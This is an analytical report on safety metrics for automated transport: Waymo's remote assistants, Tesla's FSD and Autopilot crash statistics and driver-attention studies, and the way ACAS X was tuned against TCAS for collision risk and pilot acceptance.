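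A remote assistant provides information or advice when a Waymo car requests it in uncertain situations, but the car still does the steering and braking. The assistant is therefore an operator of the platform, but may be a thousand miles away and see the street only through the car's cameras. Assistants also handle emergencies. On 23 January a Waymo in Santa Monica hit a child who ran into the road near a school, causing minor injuries. A remote assistant called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026).

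Waymo says an outside audit found its remote assistance programme in line with industry practice, and California's new rules set licensing and training requirements for remote assistants. The audit and the rules both concern how a company prepares its assistants. Measuring how often assistants answer wrongly would be a more direct test of safety, but overall accuracy would hide the dangerous errors, as it did for the car's checker in the previous section. A wrong "No" may send a car past children, whereas a wrong "Yes" only makes it wait unnecessarily. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 questions concern a bus with its signals on, and the assistants wrongly answer "No" to ten of those but make no other mistakes. They are 99% accurate overall but have missed 5% of the active buses.

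To calculate that miss rate, the company needs to know the right answer to each request. It could have a second person review the video afterward, or mix recorded scenes with known answers into an assistant's regular work. Neither method is cheap, and by the rule of three, even a perfect score on 300 recorded active buses would be consistent with a 1% miss rate. Recorded scenes may also be clearer than the images an assistant sees on a dark, rainy morning.

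The harm from assistants' mistakes depends on the error rate per question, how many questions the cars send, and how the cars use the replies. Assistants have more chances to be wrong if a car requests help with every parked bus. If a car had to get a second opinion before passing a possible school bus, most single mistakes would cause only short delays. In its letter, NHTSA asked Waymo what criteria the software or an assistant uses to decide that a car may pass a stopped bus. For the platform as a whole, the useful measure is how often a car passes an active bus after requesting help, per bus encountered.

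The measurements should also cover the assistants' working conditions. To learn why an assistant in Michigan missed two extended stop arms, Waymo needs to know how clear the image was, how long the assistant had to look at it and how many other cars were waiting for an answer. If a company judges its assistants mainly on response time, they will answer faster but probably make more mistakes.

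## Tesla driver assistance: miles per crash and driver attention

Tesla sells two systems that drive the car, but the driver must watch the road and take over whenever something goes wrong. Autopilot keeps the car in its lane and a set distance behind the vehicle in front. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also changes lanes, makes turns and responds to traffic lights. On its product page, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, Tesla claims seven times fewer collisions with FSD and also warns that none of these features replaces the driver.

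A crash rate for a supervised car measures the driver and the software together. It can be low because the software is good, because drivers catch its mistakes, or because they use the software only when driving is easy. The reason matters because drivers may pay less attention as the software improves.

### What Tesla counts

Tesla updated its safety report in October 2026. According to Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km*, Teslas in North America drove 9.48 billion miles with FSD engaged over twelve months and had 1,579 "major collisions". Tesla compares them with three groups:

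| Group | Miles per major collision | Major collisions per million miles |
|---|---:|---:|
| FSD engaged | 6.01 million | 0.17 |
| Tesla driven manually, with active safety features | 2.03 million | 0.49 |
| Tesla driven manually, without them (before 2014) | 0.85 million | 1.18 |
| Estimated US average | 0.66 million | 1.51 |

Active safety features include automatic emergency braking and collision warnings. A collision is major if an airbag or another single-use restraint deploys, and minor if none deploys but the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. Tesla counts collisions regardless of fault, and attributes one to FSD if the system was active at any point in the five seconds before impact.

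These definitions work for collisions between cars but can miss crashes that kill pedestrians. If a 2,000 kg car hits a 75 kg person at 50 km/h, conservation of momentum implies that the car slows by only about 1.8 km/h. Unless a restraint deploys, the collision counts as neither major nor minor. Tesla acknowledges on its methodology page that federal data on deaths include some crashes that are difficult to detect or in which no restraint deployed.

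Tesla claims that FSD has nine times fewer major collisions than the US average. To estimate that average, Tesla takes the number of vehicles in police-reported crashes where at least one passenger vehicle was towed away, and divides it by the miles driven by all US vehicles. In a letter to NHTSA published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026), two senators object that many tow-away crashes are too mild to set off an airbag, and that Tesla could have used a federal category for airbag crashes. Using the broader category raises the average crash rate, which makes FSD look better. Leaving out unreported crashes lowers it, so some of the errors may cancel out.

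Even if the US average were exact, FSD could account for at most a factor of three in the ninefold difference, because recent Teslas driven manually already go 3.1 times as far between major collisions as the average American vehicle. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman dismissed an earlier edition of the report as "marketing puffery", partly because the average US car is more than 12 years old.

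### Motorway miles and city miles

Tesla's older Autopilot reports had a more basic problem, because they compared Autopilot's crash rate with a federal benchmark that covers all roads. People use Autopilot mainly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets (Electrek, 2025).

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that cars crash 0.5 times per million miles on motorways and 2.0 times in cities, and that the software has no effect on either rate. Suppose also that motorways account for 90% of assisted miles and 40% of ordinary miles.

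Assisted: 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 2.0 = 0.65

Ordinary: 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 2.0 = 1.40

1 − 0.65/1.40 ≈ 0.54

Assisted driving has 54% fewer crashes per mile, although the software prevented no crashes. More data would not help, because another billion miles with the same mix of driving would produce the same 54% difference.

The remedy is to compare driving on the same types of road, as Waymo does more finely with its map cells. Tesla has published the figures needed for this in *Article 39*, a dashboard of evidence for European regulators. They cover major collisions in North America from January to October 2025. The figures for manual driving are for cars with active safety features.

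| Type of road | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | FSD, per million miles | Manual, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Motorway | 63% | 46% | 0.12 | 0.21 | 45% |
| Main road | 11% | 10% | 0.14 | 0.46 | 69% |
| Urban through street | 22% | 33% | 0.38 | 0.76 | 50% |
| Local street | 4% | 11% | 0.60 | 1.00 | 40% |

Across all roads, FSD had 0.20 major collisions per million miles and manual driving had 0.51, a reduction of 61%. On the same mix of roads as FSD, manual driving would have had a rate of 0.39, which lowers the reduction to 49%, so road mix explains only part of the reduction. Drivers using FSD had 382 major collisions, compared with about 750 expected at the manual rates on those roads, a difference too large to be plausibly due to chance.

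The headline figures in Tesla's October report do not include this correction. The report separately gives a figure of six times fewer collisions than the US average on roads other than motorways. But federal sources do not divide crashes by road type in a way that matches Tesla's data. Tesla instead split the US average using the proportions in its own manually driven fleet, so the sixfold figure is not an independent check on the ninefold one.

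### Vehicle age, drivers and missing crashes

Comparing Teslas with Teslas removes most, but not all, of the effect of vehicle age. In the dashboard's collision figures, the FSD group contains only cars with Hardware 4, a recent generation of Tesla's cameras and computer. The manual group also includes older Teslas with active safety features. Tesla used a better comparison in its study of lane changes, where both groups were Hardware 4 cars whose owners had enabled FSD.

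Tesla does not adjust for who is driving, and says it cannot adjust the fleet data for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. A driver may well use FSD on a clear afternoon and drive manually in heavy rain. If both drives are on the same type of road, the correction for road type does not account for the difference in conditions.

Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, reanalyzed Tesla's early Autopilot figures in *Normalizing crash risk of partially automated vehicles under sparse data*. Before any adjustment, Autopilot's crash rate was about 43% lower than the comparison group's. Correcting for road type reduced the difference to about 10%, and also correcting for drivers' ages made Autopilot's rate about 11% higher. Goodall had to take his estimates of road use and age from other sources, so his result is more a test of how much the claimed benefit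 depended on these factors than a measurement of Autopilot's effect.

If FSD had no effect on crashes, drivers would have to be choosing it for trips about half as dangerous as their manual ones, on the same types of road, to produce the dashboard's figures. Good weather and cautious drivers alone seem unlikely to explain a difference that large, although the newer cars also contribute. If this were the only evidence, I would conclude that supervised FSD probably prevents some airbag crashes, but that nobody outside Tesla can say how many.

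The five-second window also affects the count. NHTSA's crash-reporting order covers any crash in which the system was on within the previous 30 seconds, as the senators point out. If FSD drifts towards a barrier and the driver grabs the wheel, loses control and crashes eight seconds later, Tesla counts the crash as manual. A 30-second window can include crashes that FSD didn't cause, because a car at 65 mph travels about half a mile in that time and the driver may make an unrelated mistake. Tesla could publish both counts, and a large difference between them would be informative.

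Some crashes may never reach Tesla's count, because a severe impact can destroy the equipment that transmits the data. NHTSA's data provide a rough check on the count. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) found 950 Tesla driver-assistance crashes with airbag deployments in those data for January to September 2026. That is a rate of about 1,270 a year, lower than Tesla's 1,579 major collisions, so Tesla's safety report does not seem to leave out a large group of crashes that Tesla reports to NHTSA. But both counts depend on what Tesla knows, so a crash could be missing from both.

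Motorhead, a critic of the company, argues that FSD is becoming less safe because airbag crashes away from motorways rose 186% in a year. That rise means little unless it is compared with the increase in miles over the same period. Tesla's twelve-month total more than doubled in about eight months, from the 4.4 billion miles that Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* reported in February. Over those months, the distance per major collision rose from 5.3 to 6.0 million miles. Motorhead also found that the share of FSD miles driven away from motorways grew from 36% to 42% in about a year, which should have raised the overall crash rate.

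### The case for Tesla's claim

Few safety studies cover billions of miles driven by cars with the same sensors and the same rules for recording a crash. Tesla says it spent several months auditing the dashboard's collision data with the RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority.

Frequent updates are another advantage. On urban through streets, FSD's major-collision rate fell 43% between 2024 and 2025, while the rate for manual driving barely changed. A constant difference between FSD users and other drivers could not produce that fall. New users with different habits might explain part of it, but better software is a reasonable explanation for the rest. FSD's motorway rate rose 17%, which could be due to chance.

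The benefit varies by region. techAU's *Driving with FSD enabled is definitively safer after 160 million km* gives one collision per 1.78 million km with FSD in Australia and New Zealand, a rate 40% lower than the one per 1.07 million km in manual driving. Early figures from a small fleet can easily overstate the benefit. EVwire reports that Tesla's advantage in Europe fell from 5.2 times over 65 million km to 4.1 times over 102 million km. If the manual rate stayed the same, the advantage over the latest 37 million km was about threefold.

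techAU also treats a discount from the insurer Zurich for Australian drivers who use FSD as confirmation of its safety. A discount shows that Zurich is willing to bet on lower claims, which is worth something, but its claims data would be much stronger evidence.

### Autopilot drivers who did not react

NHTSA opened an investigation of Autopilot in August 2021, after Teslas had hit stopped emergency vehicles. By the time it closed the case in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 crashes. It set aside 489 of them because the data were inadequate, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off, or the crash was otherwise unrelated.

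In 145 of the remaining 467 crashes, the car left the road in slippery conditions, and in 111 it left the road after the driver had accidentally switched off the automatic steering. In the other 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least brake for. Those 211 crashes killed 14 people and injured 49. NHTSA identified 59 crashes in which the hazard was visible for at least five seconds, the time a car at 65 mph takes to cover about 145 metres. In 19 of those 59, the hazard was visible for ten seconds or more.

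NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers engaged, given how freely they could use it. Many of the cars checked attention mainly by sensing force on the steering wheel, but a driver can rest a hand on the wheel while looking at a phone.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled just over two million cars, although it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis. A software update made the warnings more prominent, added checks when drivers switched on the automatic steering, and suspended its use for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a query into whether the update was adequate. It cited 20 crashes in cars that had the update, and noted that part of the remedy was optional and easy to reverse. The query was still open in late 2025.

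Collision Repair Mag's *Self Assessment* gives Tesla's figures for the third quarter of 2025 as one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot and one per 993,000 miles without it. InsideEVs' *Tesla Says Autopilot Is Getting Better. But It's Crashing More* describes that quarter as the third in a row in which the figures had worsened. By examining individual crashes, NHTSA found that drivers were failing to react to hazards in plain view, which neither the high miles per crash nor the gradual decline would have revealed.

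### The investigations of Full Self-Driving

In October 2024, after four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian, NHTSA began investigating how FSD handles sun glare, fog and airborne dust. FSD relies on cameras, and is supposed to detect when their view is poor and alert the driver.

Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that NHTSA upgraded the investigation in March 2026 to an engineering analysis, often the last stage before a recall. By then it covered 3.2 million vehicles and nine incidents. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system either did not detect that its cameras were impaired or did not alert the driver until just before impact. Tesla has updated the detection software, but the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes.

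In these crashes, unlike those in the Autopilot case, the driver may have had no useful warning. A measure of how quickly drivers respond to alerts would also miss these crashes, since there was no alert or no time to respond. NHTSA added that limitations in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting of such crashes. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* found that Tesla had redacted, or asked to redact, nearly all of the 55 documents in the public file.

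In October 2025, NHTSA opened a second investigation, covering about 2.9 million vehicles, into traffic violations such as driving through red lights or into the wrong lane. It started with 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries, and had at least 80 by December. As with Waymo and school buses, a crash rate leaves out most of these violations.

Monthly crash counts are weaker evidence. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports 236 Tesla driver-assistance crashes in July 2026, four of them fatal. Tesla's cars were averaging about 790 million FSD miles a month. At the national death rate, that distance would result in about nine deaths. But the national rate includes old cars, motorcycles and dangerous country roads, so new cars under supervision should be expected to have a lower one.

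*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes further deaths in federal records so heavily redacted that the public can learn little about the causes. Knowing that the system was on is not enough to assign a cause. In a fatal crash covered in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026), the driver had overridden the software. A driver may override the software to try to prevent a crash, but an override can also cause one.

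### How drivers change with practice

*Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan et al., 2021), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, followed 20 volunteers in Massachusetts. Ten drove a Range Rover with adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and distance, and ten drove a Volvo that could also steer within its lane. After a month, the Volvo drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement while using the steering system as they had been at the start. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. The sample was small, but the study tracked the same people long enough to detect a change that a one-hour test drive would have missed.

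In 2024 the IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a study of 14 people who were new to Autopilot. Over about 12,000 miles with the system on, the drivers triggered 3,858 attention warnings. They usually responded within about three seconds, often by nudging the wheel, and after the first week the number of warnings that escalated fell by 64%. The drivers had learned to respond to the warnings, but this doesn't show that they had learned to watch the road. About half of the warnings came when a driver already had at least one hand on the wheel, so the number of warnings was also a poor measure of inattention.

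In 2024 the IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, reported no convincing evidence that partial automation prevented additional crashes, whereas automatic braking clearly did. They used crash reports and insurance claims for BMW and Nissan cars to compare cars that had partial automation with similar cars that had only crash-avoidance features, such as automatic braking.

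That does not rule out a benefit from FSD, which is a different and newer system. Insurance records also show whether a car has a feature, but generally not whether the driver was using it. If drivers used it for 20% of their miles and it prevented 30% of crashes on those miles, total crashes would fall by only 6%, which a study could easily miss. The design does avoid one of the main weaknesses in Tesla's comparison by counting all of a car's crashes, including those on trips where the driver chose not to use the system.

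### Measuring supervision directly

Suppose FSD makes a dangerous error 100 times per million miles and drivers fail to catch one in 1,000 of them, which results in 0.1 crashes per million miles. An update then cuts the errors to 10 per million miles, but drivers relax and miss one in 50, so the crash rate doubles to 0.2. This invented example shows how better software can make the car less safe. A person who drives 13,000 miles a year would meet a dangerous error about every nine months before the update and about every eight years after it, and few people stay alert for that long.

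A company needs to measure drivers' attention to detect a decline before crashes increase. Cabin cameras can record the share of time that a driver looks away from the road and how often a single glance lasts longer than two seconds. The second measure is more useful because ten half-second glances at a mirror take the same total time as one five-second look at a phone, but the long look is more dangerous. The company should compare these measurements with those of the same drivers on the same roads without the system, and continue doing so for months.

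Tesla already collects some data on driver attention. Its dashboard shows that 2.5% of 513 million FSD lane changes, or about 13 million, were preceded within seven seconds by an attention or hands-on-wheel warning. This figure counts only the inattention that the monitor detected. Tesla also found that drivers made a relevant safety check before more than 90% of FSD lane changes. Compared with manual driving, these checks were slightly more frequent before lane changes to the left and considerably more frequent before those to the right. But the drivers were mostly trained Tesla operators in Europe, and looking at the car's screen counted as a check. Tesla reports similar results from demonstration drives by people without that training.

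The fatigue figures are harder to interpret. Tesla recorded 0.44 fatigue events per 1,000 motorway miles with FSD and 1.34 in manual driving. FSD may well make long journeys less tiring, but if the detector relies partly on signs such as a car wandering in its lane, it will also find fewer of those signs when the software is steering. An independent measure of drowsiness, such as how long the eyes stay closed, would show whether drivers are less tired with FSD.

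Takeover time should run from the moment a hazard becomes visible, or from the alert if there is one, to an effective response. Touching the wheel does not count as one, because a driver may do that before understanding the situation. The slowest responses matter most because those drivers are the most likely to crash. If 95% of drivers recover control within three seconds and the rest need ten, the average is about 3.4 seconds at most, and a safety case based on that average would not account for them. Researchers can measure takeover time safely in a simulator or on a test track, although drivers there may be expecting a hazard.

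Assessing how drivers respond to warnings requires measuring how quickly they look back at the road and how often the monitor fails to warn someone who is looking away. A company could estimate the rate of missed warnings by having people review a random sample of cabin video, with the drivers' consent. Without that estimate, it could reduce its warning count by making the monitor less sensitive.

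The most useful measure may be how often a driver's intervention prevents a crash. Most takeovers are for convenience, such as choosing a different parking space, so the raw number of takeovers has the same weakness as California's old disengagement reports. An analyst can replay each takeover in a simulator to estimate what would have happened without it. Another useful measure is how often the software brakes or steers away from a danger the driver had not noticed. Together, the two counts would separate the software's contribution from the driver's, though both depend on how well the simulator predicts the behaviour of other road users.

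A randomised trial could measure the combined effect without a simulator. Tesla could give FSD to randomly chosen owners who lack it and compare all their crashes with those of similar owners who did not receive it. The count would include any crashes that happened with FSD switched off because the driver had lost the habit of paying attention. With a million cars in each group driving 1,000 miles, the manual rate implies about 500 major collisions in the group without FSD. If the other group used FSD for 30% of their miles and it halved their risk on those miles, they would have about 425, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. Tesla has more than three million cars in the United States, but many owners already have FSD and some older cars can't run it, so a trial might have to use fewer cars and run for several months.

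## Aircraft collision avoidance: collision risk and nuisance alerts

Large passenger and cargo aircraft worldwide must carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. MIT Lincoln Laboratory and other organisations developed a successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Like Tesla's driver assistance, both systems depend on a person responding properly. During design, the ACAS X developers therefore assessed both the collision risk and how acceptable pilots would find the alerts.

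Developers of new collision avoidance systems have had to rely on simulated encounters and on events that happen more often than collisions, because mid-air collisions are too rare to count. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) puts the rate for jet transports at about one per 100 million flight hours. By the rule of three, showing that a new system is no worse would take 300 million flight hours without a collision.

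### How TCAS chooses an advisory

TCAS sends radio signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to estimate each aircraft's position. When an aircraft looks like a possible threat, pilots hear "Traffic, traffic" and start looking for it. If the danger grows, TCAS issues a resolution advisory to climb, descend, level off or limit vertical speed, but never to turn.

To decide whether to alert, TCAS extends both flight paths in straight lines and checks how soon and how closely the aircraft will pass. It then works out the effect of a climb and of a descent, assuming that the pilot reacts after five seconds and accelerates at 0.25 g. TCAS picks the direction that gives more separation, and then the gentlest vertical speed that gives enough.

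Pilots don't always respond to advisories as the designers of TCAS assumed. On 1 July 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after TCAS had advised one crew to climb and the other to descend. The crew told to climb descended instead, following an air traffic controller's instructions. According to *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012), TCAS could have prevented the collision by changing the other crew's advisory from descend to climb, but its logic did not allow this.

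Engineers later changed the logic to handle that situation, but TCAS has many interacting rules and is hard to modify. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013) report in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System for Safe, Suitable, and Acceptable* that version 7.1 contained only a few changes and still took nearly six years to develop and validate.

### How ACAS X calculates its advisories

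The ACAS X developers described the whole problem as a Markov decision process, a standard way of modelling a series of decisions under uncertainty, rather than writing rules for each situation. Each state is a possible combination of the two aircraft's positions and velocities, and there may be as many as 10 million states. The actions are the possible advisories, including no advisory. For each state and action, the model gives the probability of each possible next state. The developers also assigned a very large penalty to a near collision and small penalties to alerting the pilots or changing an advisory.

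A computer then finds the action with the lowest expected total cost in every state:

J(s) = min over a of [ C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) J(s′) ]

Here J(s) is the lowest expected cost from state s onward, C(s, a) is the immediate cost of action a, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state will be s′. The calculation starts at the moment the aircraft would pass each other, when each state is either a near collision or a miss, and works backwards one step at a time. This method, called dynamic programming, avoids listing every possible pair of flight paths. In 2012 the calculation took about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes.

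Suppose, as an invented example, that a near collision has a penalty of 1,000 and an alert has a penalty of 5. In one state, the chance of a near collision is 2% without an alert and 0.1% with a climb advisory. The expected penalty is 20 with no alert and 6 with the climb advisory, so the table entry is "climb". If the developers raised the penalty for an alert to 25, the expected penalty for the climb advisory would be 26 and the system would not alert, leaving a 2% chance of a near collision. Raising the alert penalty can reduce nuisance alerts, but raising it too far will also remove alerts that pilots need.

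In flight, ACAS X updates its estimate every second. Because the sensors are imperfect, it keeps a set of possible states, weights each one, and uses the table to find the best advisory given all of them. If the two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, waiting a moment to see which ends up higher may be better than sending a pilot the wrong way, but TCAS has no such delay.

ACAS X uses automated planning. A computer calculates its advisories from a model and a set of penalties rather than learning them from examples, although MGHPCC's *ACAS X*, a page from a Massachusetts computing centre, calls it machine learning. Developers do use radar data to help estimate how aircraft move. Researchers have separately trained neural networks to imitate the advisory table for ACAS Xu, the version for larger unmanned aircraft, reducing the storage needed from about two gigabytes to a few megabytes.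 Because the networks only approximate the table, somebody has to check that they don't give dangerous advice in states where the table would not.

### The metrics for safety and acceptance

A near mid-air collision happens when two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The main safety metric is the risk ratio, which is the probability of a near mid-air collision with the collision avoidance system divided by the probability without it. A ratio of 0.05 means the system removes 95% of the risk.

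The remaining risk has two parts. Unresolved risk comes from near collisions that the system failed to prevent. Induced risk comes from near collisions that the system caused, for example by advising a climb into the path of an aircraft that would have passed safely overhead. Suppose that 1,000 simulated encounters would end in near collisions without the system. If it fails to prevent 20 of those and causes 10 others, the risk ratio is 30/1,000, or 0.03. A system that failed to prevent 30 and caused none would have the same ratio, but its designers would only need to reduce unresolved risk.

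Advisory rates are usually expressed per flight hour. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, a study for the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) found 1,256 initial advisories in over nine million flight hours. That is about one per 7,000 hours, so a pilot who flies 700 hours a year would get one about every ten years.

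Many of these alerts are unnecessary. Holland and colleagues report that more than 80% of US TCAS alerts occur during normal operations. About half occur when an aircraft under air traffic control passes one flying by sight, with a planned vertical gap of 500 feet. Both aircraft are where they should be, but the gap is small enough to trigger TCAS.

Pilots also find some alerts harder to accept than others. Holland and colleagues counted climb and descend advisories as disruptive because they require a change of altitude, whereas an advisory to level off often matches what the pilot already intended. They also counted reversals, where "climb" becomes "descend" or vice versa, and crossings, where the advisory takes the aircraft through the other aircraft's altitude. A crossing is sometimes the safest option, but pilots are reluctant to climb towards an aircraft above them.

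### The comparison with TCAS

To compare collision risk with TCAS and ACAS X, Holland and colleagues simulated millions of encounters using a statistical model built from nine months of US radar data. They ran both systems on the same encounters, with the same sensor errors and standard pilot response.

| Risk ratio | TCAS | ACAS X |
|---|---:|---:|
| Induced | 1.62% | 0.81% |
| Unresolved | 1.90% | 0.67% |
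| Total | 3.60% | 1.48% |

ACAS X had 59% less collision risk overall, and it improved on both parts of the ratio. (The published total for TCAS is slightly more than the sum of its parts.)

The team replayed more than 100,000 real encounters recorded by radar around busy US airports. ACAS X issued 59% fewer alerts than TCAS according to the summary of results, although the text elsewhere gives 50%. It also issued 28% fewer disruptive alerts, 53% fewer crossings and about two-thirds fewer reversals. The developers wanted it to match or beat TCAS on every metric, but it strengthened advisories 6% more often, for example by telling a climbing pilot to climb faster. They attribute this to ACAS X starting with the least disruptive advisory that should be safe and strengthening it only if necessary.

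The replayed encounters favour ACAS X in one respect, because the radars recorded them only when TCAS had issued an advisory. The sample therefore excludes encounters in which only ACAS X would alert, and the reduction in alerts across all flights could be smaller than 59%. The team partly addressed this by also simulating common procedures, such as approaches to parallel runways, whether or not TCAS had alerted.

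### Nine rounds of retuning

The first version of ACAS X in this programme would have been very unpleasant to fly with, because it produced nearly five times as many reversals as TCAS and 54% more crossings. In one encounter it reversed its advice ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to keep the aircraft apart.

The developers revised the costs nine times over fifteen months. After each round, specialists reviewed the statistics and individual encounters, hundreds in all, and listed the behaviour they wanted to change. All three authors are pilots, and the team had a flight-deck simulator in which people could fly with different versions of the logic. The reviewers accepted a reversal only if the other aircraft had manoeuvred after the first advisory and made that advisory unsafe. Otherwise, they judged that ACAS X should have chosen a better first advisory.

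To reduce reversals, the developers raised the penalty for the first one and made the penalty for a second infinite, which rules it out. The early versions issued fewer alerts than TCAS but more climb and descend advisories, which are disruptive. The team raised the general penalty for alerting and added one that grew with the difference between the aircraft's current and advised vertical speeds. Over the next six rounds, level-off and preventive advisories replaced many of the climbs and descents.

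All nine versions had a substantially lower risk ratio than TCAS. If the team had looked only at the risk ratio, it could have stopped after the first round and given pilots a system that repeatedly changed its advice. The simulated pilots always followed the advice, even when it was confusing.

### Why acceptance is a safety metric

The risk ratios in the comparison apply when pilots follow the advisories. Let r be that ratio and p the probability that pilots follow. If they ignore an advisory, the risk is the same as without the system, which is a ratio of 1. The overall ratio is then:

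R = p × r + (1 − p)

Take an invented system with r = 0.05, whose advisories pilots follow 90% of the time:

R = 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.145

A second system has a better algorithm, with r = 0.02, but so many nuisance alerts that pilots follow only 60% of its advisories:

R = 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 = 0.412

The second system has nearly three times the risk of the first, even though its algorithm is better. A drop in compliance from 90% to about 87% would be enough to cancel out the better algorithm's advantage.

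If pilots followed 60% of advisories from either system in the published comparison, the same formula would give an overall ratio of 0.422 for TCAS and 0.409 for ACAS X, a reduction of only 3%. If better alerts raised compliance with ACAS X to 70%, its ratio would fall to 0.310, 26% lower than that of TCAS. Once r is this small, raising compliance reduces the overall ratio much more than improving the algorithm further.

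Flight Safety Foundation quotes a specialist, Castle, as saying that engineers could design a perfectly safe system that alerted pilots all the time. Such a system would be safe only if pilots kept responding to its alerts. The same problem affects maintenance crews who receive too many false fault predictions.

The formula is a simplification. A pilot may respond weakly or late, which is usually better than not responding, or may manoeuvre opposite to the advisory, which can be worse. The other aircraft may also have TCAS and avoid the collision on its own. Most importantly, the formula uses a single value of p, as if pilots were equally likely to comply in every encounter.

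### How often pilots follow TCAS advisories

Londner and Moss (2017), in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, examined 80,955 US encounters in which the first advisory was to climb or descend. They counted a pilot as responding if the aircraft reached at least 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds, although the advisories call for 1,500. Even by this standard, pilots responded in only 56% of these encounters.

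The response rate varied widely with the situation. When the advisory went against the aircraft's current climb or descent, pilots responded 29% of the time. On approaches to parallel runways, they responded to only 7% of such advisories. Nearly all of those were instructions to climb, which would mean abandoning the landing, and the pilots could often see the other aircraft on its way to the next runway. US rules allow pilots to disregard an advisory if they have definitely seen the aircraft that caused it and can stay clear of it. Many of the ignored advisories were therefore probably harmless, so 56% shouldn't be used unadjusted in the formula as the compliance rate in dangerous encounters.

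Londner and Moss simulated nearly four million safety-critical encounters to test how variation in pilot response affects collision risk. In one version, pilots responded to climb and descend advisories at the same average rate of 66% in every encounter. In another, the rate depended on the details of the encounter. Collision risk was higher in the second version because pilots were less likely to respond in the encounters where responding would have helped most.

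Suppose half the collision risk comes from encounters where following the advisory removes 50% of the risk, and pilots follow it 90% of the time. The other half comes from encounters where following it removes all the risk, but pilots do so only 30% of the time. The average compliance is 60% and the average benefit is 75%, which suggests a risk ratio of 1 − 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.55. Calculating the ratio for each group and then averaging the two gives 0.625. An evaluation that used the average compliance and benefit would therefore understate the risk, even though both averages are correct.

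The European figures depend heavily on how analysts define compliance. Drozdowski and Michalski, in *What's Going On Up There?*, report that pilots followed only 38% of advisories, and that in 58% of cases they either did not follow the advisory or flew in the opposite direction. IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, emphasises the 34% who manoeuvred in the opposite direction. These figures come from a strict method that measured vertical speed eight seconds after the advisory. But a pilot in level flight who takes the standard five seconds to react, and then accelerates as expected, can't quite reach the advised descent rate in that time, and an aircraft that was climbing will be even further off.

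Michalski and Drozdowski also used a second method that allows for reaction time and limits on acceleration. By this method, pilots followed 55% of advisories, responded weakly to 31%, didn't respond to 9% and responded in the opposite direction to 1%. Most of the responses to level-off advisories that the strict method classed as "opposite" were only late. For advisories to stop climbing, the share classed as opposite fell from 42% at eight seconds to 14% at sixteen.

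Even by the more generous method, pilots fully followed only about 31% of advisories to climb or descend, which matter most, or about 70% if weak responses are counted. The American and European rates differ less than 56% and 31% suggest, because many responses that European analysts called weak would have passed the American test.

The danger from non-compliance is harder to measure. In the closest encounters, the average vertical gap between aircraft was 625 feet when pilots followed a climb advisory and 297 feet when they did not respond, but the first average comes from only two encounters. FlightGlobal quotes EUROCONTROL as saying that the study was "not well placed" to determine directly whether non-compliance had made flying less safe.

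Pilots can also prevent advisories from appearing. In a 14-day sample of about 122,000 European airline flights, 0.6% spent at least five minutes in a mode that gives only traffic warnings, and on another 1.4% TCAS was broken, switched off or not installed. Michalski and Drozdowski think crew mistakes caused most of the flights in the warnings-only mode. They excluded low altitudes, where pilots sometimes select this mode on purpose. Smith writes in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization for Closely Spaced Parallel Operations through Surrogate Modeling* (2013) that TCAS alerts so often on parallel approaches that pilots often inhibit its advisories there. A pilot who does this has no advisory to follow if the other aircraft does turn towards them.

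This is the best evidence that nuisance alerts reduce protection, but it comes from one type of approach and doesn't show how much compliance would improve if an airliner had ACAS X instead of TCAS. Reversals, crossings and disruptive alerts are leading indicators of acceptance, but nobody can confirm that they predict compliance until enough pilots have flown with the new system. Making advisories easier to follow is another way to raise compliance. Airbus offers functions that help crews fly advisories correctly and that reduce the number of advisories in congested airspace.

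### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on US fighter aircraft is conventional automation, with no machine learning, and doesn't need the pilot to respond. A computer continuously predicts the path the aircraft would take in an emergency recovery and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to run out of room to recover, the system takes control, rolls the wings level, pulls up and then hands control back to the pilot.

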